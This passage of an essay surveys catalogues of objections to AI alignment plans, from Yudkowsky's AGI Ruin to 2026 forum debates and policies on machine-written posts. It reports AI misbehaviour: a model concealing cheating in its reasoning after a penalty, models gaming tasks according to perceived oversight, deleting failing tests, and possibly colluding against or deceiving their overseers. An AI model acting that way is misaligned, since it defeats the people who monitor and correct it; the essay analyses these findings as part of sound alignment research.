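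None of these objections counts against using human approval to train a chatbot. They apply to the proposal because the proposer wanted the AI to do something that people couldn't check, or couldn't survive if it went wrong. She could have worked through the entries herself in perhaps half an hour, without an expert, if she was willing to apply them to her own plan.

### Who matches the objection to the plan?

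Yudkowsky leaves that matching to his readers, since *AGI Ruin* is about types of plan and hardly discusses particular research programmes. Soares did it himself in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, also published in 2022. He checked whether about a dozen plans, most of them from named researchers, addressed one particular difficulty.

Soares calls the difficulty the "sharp left turn". At some point an AI's abilities may start to work in many new situations where whatever kept it well-behaved does not. He thinks something like this happened to humans, who gained most of their power over the world from culture and technology rather than from further changes in their genes. He asks how each plan would keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through such a change.

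One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to make an AI keep pursuing even a simple physical goal, such as maximizing diamond production, once its abilities grow rapidly. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, because it depends on what the listener understands and what counts as misleading. He concludes that the plan amounts to wishing that someone had already solved the problem.

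He responds at more length to the hope that ELK, the problem in ARC's contest, can be solved by training a reporter alongside the main AI. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. This person gets good at reading what the animals see, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, which the person can't read. A reporter might fail just as suddenly. If it kept up with the main AI, it would be a very powerful AI itself, and somebody would have to keep it honest through the same change.

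Some plans survive the general objection, at least in part. Wentworth was looking for evidence that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If they do, researchers might be able to find a concept such as "diamond" inside an unfamiliar AI. Soares doubted that this would work but agreed that it would solve a large part of the problem if it did. He also supported work on understanding the internals of AIs, although he thought few researchers had ambitious enough goals. He was slightly surprised by how many research directions were at least somewhat relevant to the difficulty. A general objection is more useful when some plans survive it, because proposers can then see what a better plan would look like.

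The post also shows that a critic who answers many people at once can misrepresent them. Most of the dialogues are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood them, sometimes making their ideas stupider than they are. He showed a few dialogues to the people concerned, but this delayed the post, so he did not consult most of the others.

Only the part about Stuart Armstrong consists of real quotations. Armstrong wanted an AI's goals to adjust as its picture of the world changes, and his team had tested an image classifier on faces whose expressions didn't match the words written over them. Given a smiling face labelled "sad", the classifier was supposed to detect that its training fitted two different rules and prompt people to say which one they meant. After an exchange of e-mails, Soares thought this was a sensible tool but still couldn't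 see how it would help after a sharp left turn. He could raise the same difficulty against each plan instead of inventing a new objection, but he still had to understand the plan.

In reply to Rob Bensinger's challenge, Wentworth linked three essays that each dealt with a part of OpenAI's plan. He offered *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* in response to training on human feedback and OpenAI's general outlook, *Rant on Problem Factorization* to AI debate and similar methods, and *Godzilla Strategies* to using AI to help align AI. He added that this was not a comprehensive catalogue of the plan's problems. Readers knew which essay was meant for which part, but they still had to read all three and decide how far each applied to OpenAI's proposal.

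### An objection with a proof

A theorem is harder to reject than entry 16, which a proposer can dismiss by rejecting the comparison with evolution. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved a theorem about plans in which an AI watches what people do, works out what they want and helps them get it. Researchers call working out what people want from what they do inverse reinforcement learning.

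The plan is difficult because people make mistakes. A man who eats a second slice of cake may want it, or he may want to lose weight but have little self-control. An AI that sees only the eating has to guess both his goals and how well he pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both, even with a preference for simple explanations.

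They describe a person in three parts. The policy π is what she does in every possible situation. The reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants to take it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

Suppose the AI already knows π perfectly, so that watching her for longer would teach it nothing. For any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, since p can ignore R and always produce π. Her behaviour therefore rules out no goal. The AI can't find a safe compromise either, because whatever it does, there is some possible goal for which it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

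Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same facts, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One might expect this to eliminate the silly explanations, but at least three of them are very simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
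- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses the worst option.

To see why they are simple, take the shortest program that produces any correct explanation (p, R). A few more instructions will make it apply p to R, which gives π, and then build one of the silly explanations from π. If those instructions have length c, then

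K(silly explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation) + c.

No explanation is shorter than the simplest one, so the silly ones are within c of the best possible score.

The same reasoning shows that an AI can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Switching the two signs takes only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. A man who takes an umbrella whenever it rains may be a good planner who wants to stay dry, or he may want to get wet and reliably do whatever most defeats that goal.

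These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would recognise as correct is more complex than the silly ones. The correct explanation has to specify every bias in detail, for instance why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them. The conjecture matters less than it might seem, because a preference for simplicity already fails if it can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

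The theorem rules out the most obvious patches in advance. Collecting more observations doesn't help, because the AI in the proof already has them all, and neither does telling the AI to look for the simplest account. A proposer has to add an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Real mistakes follow patterns, but existing methods often assume that people choose well apart from random slips.

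A better assumption may well exist. People judge each other's goals and weaknesses every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out AIs that learn human values, one of the approaches Sotala and Yampolskiy had favoured for the long term. It shows a proposer exactly what is missing from a plan that relies on observation, and she can check the proof without trusting a critic's judgement. Few objections in alignment can be checked this way, but this one applies to far fewer proposals than an entry such as 16.

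### The catalogues of 2025

The newest catalogues go back to plain argument but are easier to search. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a large online supplement. *Resources for Introduction* tells readers not to read the supplement from end to end. Instead, they can look up a question or objection under the relevant chapter and submit it if it is missing. This suits readers who each want their own point addressed first, a demand that Yudkowsky's earlier drafts had failed to meet.

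*Resources for Chapter 11*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a self-described "grab bag" of alignment ideas and reasons for optimism. Some of its answers are simpler versions of entries in *AGI Ruin*. The answer to having AIs debate or oversee each other, a three-minute read, is that AIs clever enough to matter will probably collude. A nine-minute answer to the proposal that companies use AI only for harmless actions explains why actions that look benign may still require dangerous abilities.

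Another page of the supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, raises the same objection to two different plans. Elon Musk wanted his company xAI to build an AI that seeks the truth, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wanted one that submits to human laws and safety rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to both plans that training an AI to act in a certain way when it is young has little bearing on what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They also object to Musk's plan because an AI devoted to truth above all would find better uses for the planet's resources than keeping people happy and free. They complain that LeCun's presentation had too few specifics to criticise easily in detail, but the shared objection gave them a response to a plan with many possible readings.

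Plans to have AIs solve alignment needed separate arguments, because they don't depend on the first AI having the right goals forever. The book gives the main argument, and the supplement adds a secondary one, that people can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones. If developers keep sending an AI's plans back for revision, they may only get plans that are too complicated for them to find the flaw.

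In *The Problem*, Bensinger groups the quick fixes that people suggest for an AI with the wrong goals. Burying it underground with no connections would make it harmless but useless. Deceiving it is unlikely to work for long, because a clever system notices when its beliefs don't fit together. He cites a version of Anthropic's model Claude that the company altered in 2024 to treat the Golden Gate Bridge as the answer to every request. In some cases it noticed the contradictions in its own replies and tried to work around them. He considers the remaining fix, using unaligned AIs to align a better one, no sounder.

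MIRI doesn't expect such answers to remove the need for experts. Bensinger argues that a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment would need leaders willing and able to reject every bad proposal, even if at first that meant rejecting all of them. He thinks too few people can do this. A catalogue can help such leaders reject plans, but someone still has to recognise a plan worth accepting.

### When does a catalogue pay for itself?

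In the earlier examples, an expert needed nine hours to refute a proposal from scratch and one hour to check it against a list, so a catalogue that covers the proposal saves eight hours. If the catalogue takes 200 hours to write, it recovers that time after 200 / 8 = 25 such proposals.

That calculation assumes the catalogue covers every proposal. If it covers only a fraction f of them, the expert spends an hour checking each proposal and another nine hours on each one the catalogue misses. The average saving falls to 9f − 1 hours, so the catalogue saves as much time as it took to build after 200 / (9f − 1) proposals.

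| Share of proposals covered | Hours saved per proposal | Proposals needed to repay 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 25 |
| 75% | 5.75 | 35 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 58 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 250 |
| 10% | −0.1 | never |

A catalogue would cover roughly 75% of proposals based on Wentworth's guess about newcomers, and about 90% based on ARC's grouping of its contest entries. If either figure is typical, a catalogue saves its author as much time as it took to write within a few dozen proposals. The three contests described earlier drew 414 entries in total, so a catalogue that covered only a fifth of them would still save the 200 hours spent writing it.

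The result depends more on whether proposers accept the answer than on the 200 hours. If every proposer wrote back and took six more hours of the expert's time, the saving per proposal with full coverage would fall from eight hours to two, and the catalogue would need to answer 100 proposals to make up the 200 hours. But someone who reads the catalogue and drops her plan without contacting the expert saves the expert all nine hours, although that saving will go uncounted.

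Real catalogues may well take longer than 200 hours. Yudkowsky abandoned several drafts before *AGI Ruin*, and the credits in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention a "herculean effort". A catalogue with full coverage that took 1,000 hours to write would have to answer 125 proposals to save that much time. But the supplement credits that effort to MIRI's communications team, and Bensinger wrote most of *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed. The argument about wasted expertise concerns the hours of the few people who can judge a new plan. If they spend 40 hours reviewing a catalogue that others write, they recover that time after five proposals.

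## Do the catalogues work, and where do they go wrong?

A catalogue saves experts' time only if its objections are right. In entry 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". A mistake in a catalogue does more harm than a mistake in a single refutation, because critics repeat it against every plan that seems to fit the entry.

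### Which entries other researchers accept

Christiano replied to the list within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AIs have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that there may be no consensus about the danger until it is already serious. He also listed more than twenty disagreements, mostly without arguing for them. One was with entry 35, which predicts that AIs set to watch each other will strike a bargain. Christiano answered that such plans needn't rely on the AIs wanting to compete, because training can select AIs that compete well, for instance by finding arguments that persuade a judge.

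That summer, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their verdicts on the list. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they agreed most with nine of the 43 entries, disagreed most with four, and were most divided over sixteen. The other fourteen fell in between. Among the entries that matter most for refuting naive proposals, some won much more agreement than others.

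| Entry | Yudkowsky's claim | The team's verdict | One respondent's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Building a weak, safe AI doesn't protect anyone from other people's | Divided | A narrow AI might help people to cooperate |
| 6 | Somebody must use an AI for a pivotal act | Mostly disagreed | People could end the danger without an AI doing it for them |
| 7 | No safe task is powerful enough to count as one | Divided | There may be an engineering solution that needs no general-purpose agent |
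| 10 | Good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to dangerous situations | In between | Engineers could also train for what they want in the dangerous situations |
| 16 | Training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal | Mostly agreed | Training usually pushes the AI some way towards the goal |
| 18 | A high score doesn't prove that people got what they wanted | Mostly agreed | None |
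| 35 | Clever AIs will act together against the people playing them off | Divided | This may not apply to AIs that debate each other |

A critic who cites entry 16 or 18 against a proposal is therefore raising an objection that researchers at a leading laboratory largely share. If the critic cites entry 6, the proposer can reply that most of those researchers reject it. The researchers agreed that somebody has to end the most dangerous period, but not that a small group has to do it with one drastic act.

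These were eight people from one team, and some of them rated one- or two-sentence summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. They often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and a single rating could not express both. In a later note, the organiser wished the survey had asked for two scores, guessed that the team's views had stayed much the same or moved slightly towards disagreement, and regretted that no other group had repeated the exercise.

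### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky offers only one known case for entry 16, natural selection, and Soares draws on the same history to predict a sharp left turn. Christiano thought animal breeding was a closer comparison, because engineers shape an AI's training on purpose. He thought that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have turned out that way.

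Quintin Pope went further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that evolution shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but that people pick up their goals from their surroundings rather than directly from evolution. A woman who uses contraception in a modern city learned her goals there, so she isn't an example of a mind that trained in one environment and went wrong in another.

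Pope also argues that human power grew suddenly because culture let each generation keep what the last one had learned. People learn far faster within a lifetime than evolution can change their genes, but for most of prehistory nearly everything a person learned died with them. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because the training process directly adjusts and keeps whatever the AI learns.

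The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest the funder Open Philanthropy held to find challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and had liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. The prize is therefore only weak evidence that the essay is correct, though it is good evidence that the essay deserves an answer.

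Soares had already given part of an answer in 2022, when he said that he expected many of an AI's abilities to come from outside its training, as many human abilities come from culture. Someone discussing his post imagined an AI that thinks, acts and learns for a billion seconds of its own time, or about 32 years, before its engineers next adjust it. Such an AI could accumulate knowledge that its training never touched, as early humans did once they had culture, and this would make the comparison with evolution somewhat stronger again. The comparison is much weaker for a model that learns nearly everything in training. A proposer can therefore make real progress against entry 16 by saying how her AI will learn after training, although the entry could still be true for reasons unrelated to evolution.

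### Too vague to answer?

Christiano had a different complaint about Soares's post on the plans that miss the hard part of alignment. He couldn't tell what Soares thought would go wrong, even though he had been around MIRI for a long time and suspected that he understood its position better than virtually anyone outside it. If an ELK reporter suddenly failed, as in Soares's comparison with brain scans, Christiano wanted to know what the AI would be computing, and why the reporter would stop tracking that computation when it still matched the world. ARC regularly tried to answer such questions for particular kinds of thinking, such as long chains of logical deduction, or trial and error in a new environment. It found real problems but nothing that looked fatal. Christiano allowed that Soares might reasonably call ARC's hopes too vague to be worth engaging with, and said he had much the same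 complaint about Soares's arguments.

Wentworth defended the vaguer approach. He pointed out that stating a problem concretely may be the hardest part of solving it, in which case a researcher who works only on concrete problems will never get to the one that matters. He thought that once many plans have failed because of similar-looking obstacles, it is right to dismiss most new plans that ignore the obstacle, even if nobody can define it yet, and to spot-check one occasionally.

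Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant a few informal examples in which the difficulty defeats a particular approach. He didn't think anyone had such examples for the sharp left turn, because existing plans fail for more basic reasons. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop an eavesdropper from impersonating both sides of a conversation. A sceptic tells the cryptographer that the real difficulty is that security is really hard, which is true but doesn't help him solve the problem.

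Wentworth's rule would save a great deal of time if the obstacle is real and the critic can reliably see which plans ignore it. The discussion under the post gives some reason to doubt the second condition, because several of the people whose plans Soares had discussed wrote in to correct him:

- The main author of the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI had never offered truthfulness as a plan for alignment. The paper itself expected to meet many of the same difficulties.
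- A researcher working on ELK said that the project explicitly did not rely on asking an AI whether it was deceiving people, since the AI might not know.
- Armstrong said that having the AI ask people questions was a minor part of his method, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down.
- Wentworth, who liked Soares's side of the argument, said that his imaginary dialogue described something that had come up once in conversation and not his main work.

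Soares had said he expected mistakes of this kind. These mistakes show that a general objection shifts some of the work from the critic to the proposers, who have to explain what they really meant.

Other researchers understood the objection but thought it unlikely to matter. Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, agreed that the plans he considered didn't deal with a sharp left turn, but he didn't expect one and was working on the situations he did expect. Richard Ngo, another of the researchers in the dialogues, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. An objection that probably doesn't apply can't show that a plan will fail, though it can still be a good reason to fund other plans as well.

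### Asking for a demonstration

Computer security has a stricter standard. Someone who reports a flaw in a program is often expected to attach a proof of concept, a working attack that other people can run. Under that standard, a critic of an alignment plan would need to show a real model failing in the way the catalogue predicts. ARC's contest required only a description of a case.

Several members of the DeepMind team thought that researchers could meet it at least partly. They thought researchers could build examples in weaker AIs that are similar to the problems Yudkowsky holds will first appear in AIs that are already dangerous. One cited existing examples of AIs that interfere with their own reward and AIs that learn a goal that goes wrong in a new setting.

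Yudkowsky argues in entry 13 that producing the problems early helps only if researchers foresee all the serious ones, produce each of them in the laboratory, and find remedies that still work when the AI is far more capable. He thinks that is a lot to ask. In entry 43 he lists "we'll have to wait on experimental evidence" among the replies people give in a world that isn't going to survive.

He is right that a plan may be unsafe even if nobody has demonstrated a failure, since the fatal problem may be one that nobody can demonstrate. But demonstrations have an advantage over prose, because a critic can show every proposer the same result without first asking them to trust the critic's judgement or learn a new vocabulary. When an entry has no demonstration, the proposer can say that her case is different, and onlookers have no good way to decide.

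### Objections that rule out too much

Some entries, taken at face value, seem to rule out things that engineers already do. In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong writer lc (2026) reviewed Yudkowsky's list almost four years after its publication. lc disputed entry 23, where Yudkowsky says that accepting correction is unnatural for any AI that plans to bring about results. lc observed that by April 2026, people could give capable AI agents a seemingly endless range of tasks. When people changed the instructions halfway through, the agents didn't try to stop them and followed the new instructions.

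One reader answered that it was too early to tell, because current models aren't very coherent, meaning they don't pursue one aim consistently. He expected smarter models to be more coherent and therefore less willing to accept correction. That fits with Yudkowsky's remark in the same entry that many of these lines of reasoning may appear only at high levels of intelligence. It also makes the entry very hard to test, because any AI that accepts correction can be explained as not yet intelligent enough.

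A single vague adjective often makes an entry hard to judge. lc was frustrated by what he called weasel words, such as "powerful", and a DeepMind respondent remarked that entry 2 depended heavily on "sufficiently high". lc also wished for a stated limit on what researchers' techniques would achieve, so that he could grade it. A reader found something close in a September 2022 prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25%. Even this bet is a little ambiguous, since he might have expected the patterns to be familiar ones, but unlike any of the 43 entries, it has a date and an outcome.

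A list can also reject too many sound plans even when each entry is fairly reliable. Suppose ten entries apply to a sound plan, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly condemning it. If the mistakes are independent, the plan survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a funder who treats every entry as a veto would reject nearly two-thirds of such plans. With three entries, she would reject 27%. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes tend to occur together, which makes the loss smaller. For example, if Yudkowsky is wrong about pivotal acts, entries 5, 6, 7 and 9 all become much weaker.

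The funder can avoid most of this loss by treating an entry as a question for the proposer to answer, although somebody then has to read the answer. Shah takes roughly this attitude to the whole case for pessimism. He told Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AIs will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but many suggestive ones, enough to make the outcome plausible and justify significant effort to prevent it.

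### Do proposers get the message?

Yudkowsky doubts that reading his list will enable anyone to find such flaws. He writes in entry 41 that a core alignment researcher has to be able to write the list from scratch, without prompting, and in entry 39 that he doesn't know how to train that ability. Entry 39 was one of the four that the DeepMind team rejected most firmly. One respondent found it "wild to imagine" that progress depends on people coming up with all the arguments themselves, since no existing field works like that. Another reported having often written the same arguments, and thought the list added little except by shocking people into action. Christiano similarly replied that, by his count, ARC's report on ELK described at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the technical ones on the list, and that about half of them were not on it.

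To save an expert's time, a proposer only has to recognise in her own plan a flaw that somebody else has already described, which is a much more modest skill than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. Even so, she can fail by misunderstanding the description. In the 2026 discussion of lc's post, one reader thought that the orthogonality thesis no longer seemed true, because the AIs that companies build have fairly reasonable goals. Another explained that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce. A third complained that essentially every newcomer on social media misreads the thesis, decides it is wrong, and then distrusts much other writing on alignment.

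Length is another obstacle. A supporter who had been citing Yudkowsky's list to explain the danger found it relatively long, with more about particular technical problems than about the basics, and wrote a ten-point version instead, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

Some people do work through the entries. One forum user with his own ideas about how to align an AI answered *AGI Ruin* at such length that he advised readers to get a drink and a snack first. Proposers ought to be this conscientious with a catalogue, but somebody then has to check their long replies. lc's review also created more to check, because one reader replied to it entry by entry, defending at least seven, and others argued over single entries for many rounds.

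The numbering makes it easier to settle individual points. In entry 19 Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to aim an AI's goals at things in the world instead of at its own inputs. lc had mocked this by imagining a critic who watches an AI build a vast structure in space and still wonders whether it is only optimising what its sensors report. A reader objected that the entry is about what engineers know how to do deliberately, and is compatible with an AI coming to care about the world by accident. lc agreed that he had attacked a weaker claim than the real one and said he would remove the passage, though he still thought the argument for danger was weak. Another reader then argued that the entry had been false when Yudkowsky wrote it, so the exchange settled what the entry meant but not whether it was true.

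### What recent models have shown

A few entries can now be judged on evidence rather than argument alone. In entry 27, Yudkowsky says that penalising an AI for visible bad thoughts trains it partly to think better and partly to hide them. In 2022 the DeepMind team disagreed about how much this would matter in practice, and listed an experiment on it as possible future work.

Four years later, Google had a result from the small training run described earlier. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are worse than they first appear.

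If cheating rose by the same 26% as the signs of it, for every 100 instances of cheating at the start of the run there were about 126 at the end. Instances the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A reader who judged by the model's vocabulary would have seen a 61% fall in mentions of cheating, even though unmentioned cheating had roughly quadrupled.

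The run supports what Yudkowsky wrote about hiding. It shows no sign of the better thinking he also expected, although the model might have cheated more without the penalty. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Entry 18 has some support too. Models sometimes "task game", or get credit for a task without doing it properly. *Why do models task game* reports that in one Chinese model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, neither a clumsy habit nor a sincere attempt to do what the user wanted fully explains this behavior. Whether the model games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earns points. A simple habit wouldn't vary with the grader's ability. This behavior is still far from what Yudkowsky fears, which is an AI that takes over its graders.

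People who think alignment is easier than the list suggests can also point to evidence. Earlier models sometimes deleted a failing program's tests to make it "pass", and current ones do this less often. One of lc's readers took that as a sign that engineers can shift a model's aims from looking successful towards being successful. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

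In entry 31 Yudkowsky says that people can't learn from an AI's behaviour whether it is deceiving them if it is clever enough to choose that behaviour to mislead them. A reader of lc's post applied this to Anthropic, whose methods for detecting hidden bad aims rely partly on its models being unable to cover them up. He argued that good results from those methods become weaker evidence as models improve, and he read the company's reports as showing that justified confidence in its models was falling. lc hadn't read the reports but thought this very possible. The Argon result is real evidence, but it is therefore much weaker for a model that could have fooled the testers.

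In entry 15, Yudkowsky expects fast gains in ability to break many safeguards at once. lc wrote in April 2026 that no such jump had come and that systems had instead become steadily more capable, even though companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. Models have improved a great deal since then. A reader had already objected that steady progress doesn't imply steadily growing danger. An AI might be harmless through several versions and then, after an ordinary improvement, become able to fake its test results and tamper with the training of its successors.

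Christiano seems to have moved some way towards Yudkowsky on speed. He defines a slow transition as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He once put the chance of a fast transition at about 30%, which leaves 70% for a slow one. According to someone who had talked to him a few days earlier, he now gave the slow one only 40%. This is a large change for the list's best-known critic, though economic growth is only a rough guide to what happens inside an AI laboratory.

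lc's strongest claim was that entry 8 "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. Yudkowsky argues there that skills spread, so that nobody can build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones. lc replied that companies spend billions of dollars on training tasks for particular subjects, and that a model given more software tasks gets better at software much faster than at anything else. If that holds, engineers might build an AI that is good at parts of alignment research without also making it good at manipulating people.

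Another user, Habryka, thought the evidence supported the opposite view. He said that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that training on one narrow subject soon stops helping even with that subject. He added that models improve fastest at programming and AI research, the skills he would least like them to have. A third participant mostly agreed with lc, having thought that the newer kind of training might improve models at everything and then seen that it didn't. All three agreed that they needed numbers to answer the question. lc was sure that the AI companies had already measured how much of the gain from software training carries over to other work, but nobody in the discussion had the figure.

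## What changed when language models began writing proposals?

A catalogue saves the most time when many people send in similar plans, and language models have made plans much easier to write. Someone with a half-formed idea can describe it to a chatbot and get back several pages with headings, technical terms and a confident conclusion.

In July 2025 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were writing about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. After looking at a colleague's table, Raemon lowered the figure to about eight a day, still up from less than one. The moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon thought they rejected more than half, probably more than three-quarters, for machine-written text. Many of the people reporting discoveries may have come because chatbots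 recommended the forum. When another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such a discovery, every list included LessWrong.

Eight posts a day comes to about 2,900 a year, seven times as many as the three contests drew in about six years. If each were an alignment proposal that took nine hours to refute, answering them all would keep 13 experts busy full time. But many of the posts described a chatbot's awakening and proposed nothing, and the moderators weren't trying to refute them. One moderator later said that handling about a dozen posts a day took 5 to 15 minutes, or roughly a minute each, whereas working out which of them had any merit would take hours.

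### One reply for a whole class of authors

Raemon wanted a single post that might convince these authors that they were mistaken. Justis Mills wrote one, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025). Its intended readers include people whose chatbot has chosen a name for itself, and people who believe they and a chatbot have found a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

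Mills attributes the chatbot's praise to its training on human approval. The model is also very good at inferring from a few words what sort of person is writing, so a user who sounds like a researcher close to a breakthrough gets the replies that a film would give that researcher's assistant. Mills thinks this praise has nothing to do with the quality of the idea, and that asking for a "brutally honest" opinion only produces criticism of everything.

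Like a catalogue entry, the post criticizes a reason for believing in a plan rather than the plan itself. Mills grants that a reader's idea may be good, but the chatbot would have praised it either way. Mills advises rewriting the idea in a few sentences, without help, and showing it to other people. This would also help a critic, because a few plain sentences can usually be read in fewer ways than ten pages.

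Some of the intended readers accepted the answer. One, who had believed his theory would win rights for machines, credited Mills with saving his life. Another defended the very belief Mills was trying to remove, arguing that a score of 100 means something when the model normally gives ideas 75 to 85 points.

About eight months after the first report, Raemon was seeing fewer submissions about awakened chatbots and more about experiments. A typical author had spent months working with ChatGPT to alter a model's internals, admitted to having no expertise in machine learning, and seemed to have made a reasonable effort to check the results. These posts sounded plausible but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Language models had already increased the number of submissions, and now they were also making each one take longer to judge. The moderators disagreed about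 whether a couple of the experiments were legitimate.

Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness on a much larger scale in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. The comparison somewhat undervalues originality, since a good idea that nobody else pursued would count as a miss.

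### Polished prose as a clue

An expert who has ten minutes for a proposal can't follow every step of the argument, so she relies on signs that the writer understands the subject. Clear prose, correct technical terms and some knowledge of earlier work used to be fairly reliable signs, because a writer usually needed that understanding to produce them. One LessWrong user called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work". A language model can now supply all these signs for someone who understands very little. In the earlier screening example, a ten-minute look let through 10% of the bad proposals. If polished writing raised that to 60%, the expert's total time would rise from 79 hours to about 275, and she would find no more good plans than before.

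Polished prose can mislead writers about the quality of their own work. During a discussion of how to label machine-written text, one user regretted how long a comment had taken to write and posted a second version, which a model had written from a few notes in about a tenth of the time. Raemon preferred the original, in which the user had asked why the forum would welcome a trainee's machine-assisted research but not an outsider's. The new version included a call for a sign of quality but no explanation of how anyone would get one. The user reread the model's version, agreed with Raemon, and explained that such text looks good enough at first glance that people forget to criticise it as they would their own.

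Many experienced readers now treat a chatbot's style as a bad sign. Mills warns that these readers have seen dozens of worthless papers in that style and stop reading as soon as they recognise it, even if the author used the model only to translate or explains exactly how they used it. Mills suspects that broken English now puts readers off less. Judging papers this way saves readers time, but the style shows which tool the author used rather than whether the ideas are good, so some good ideas will go unread.

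### Rules about machine-written text

An earlier LessWrong policy barred first-time writers from submitting AI-generated text. Established users could get help from a model if they spent at least one minute on every 50 words (20 minutes for a 1,000-word post) and left out anything they hadn't verified. A minimum writing time directly addresses the problem that proposals are too quick to write, but moderators can't see how long an author spent.

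LessWrong has since changed the policy. Authors must put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block, though they may still use a model for research and light corrections. Software estimates whether a model wrote the rest and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, including those by established users. The moderators adopted the policy mainly because readers want to know what an author believes. Otherwise, a critic may question an author's confidence in a claim and refute it without knowing that the author never believed it.

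The rule has drawn objections from people who use models with care. The researcher Neel Nanda dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his widely read posts as machine output. The moderators told him those posts were fine and that the software had scored each of them zero. They would not let authors decide for themselves, because even respected users had often been wrong about whether they stood behind a model's words. Another critic counted only about 12 manual rejections for machine writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone. Software had made most of the other rejections. The critic thought good automated research should not also have to overcome prejudice about how it was produced.

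The EA Forum (2026) tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used it only for research added needless disclosures, while others opened low-effort posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. Since July 2026 the forum has labelled posts automatically, using a detector's score. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a policy suggested on the writer Gwern's website, would instead require people to improve a model's text before posting it as their own.

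arXiv, where many computer scientists post papers before any journal has reviewed them, restricted two kinds of paper in 2025. Its computer science section now generally expects a journal or conference to have reviewed and accepted a survey of the literature or a position paper before the author posts it. Both kinds are easy to produce with a language model because they need no new results, and an untested alignment plan often takes the form of a position paper. The restriction saves arXiv's moderators time, but it passes the work of judging to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also experts with research of their own to do.

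### Can a model do the judging?

If a model could refute a proposal as quickly as another model wrote it, the number of proposals would hardly matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a similar task, identifying which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

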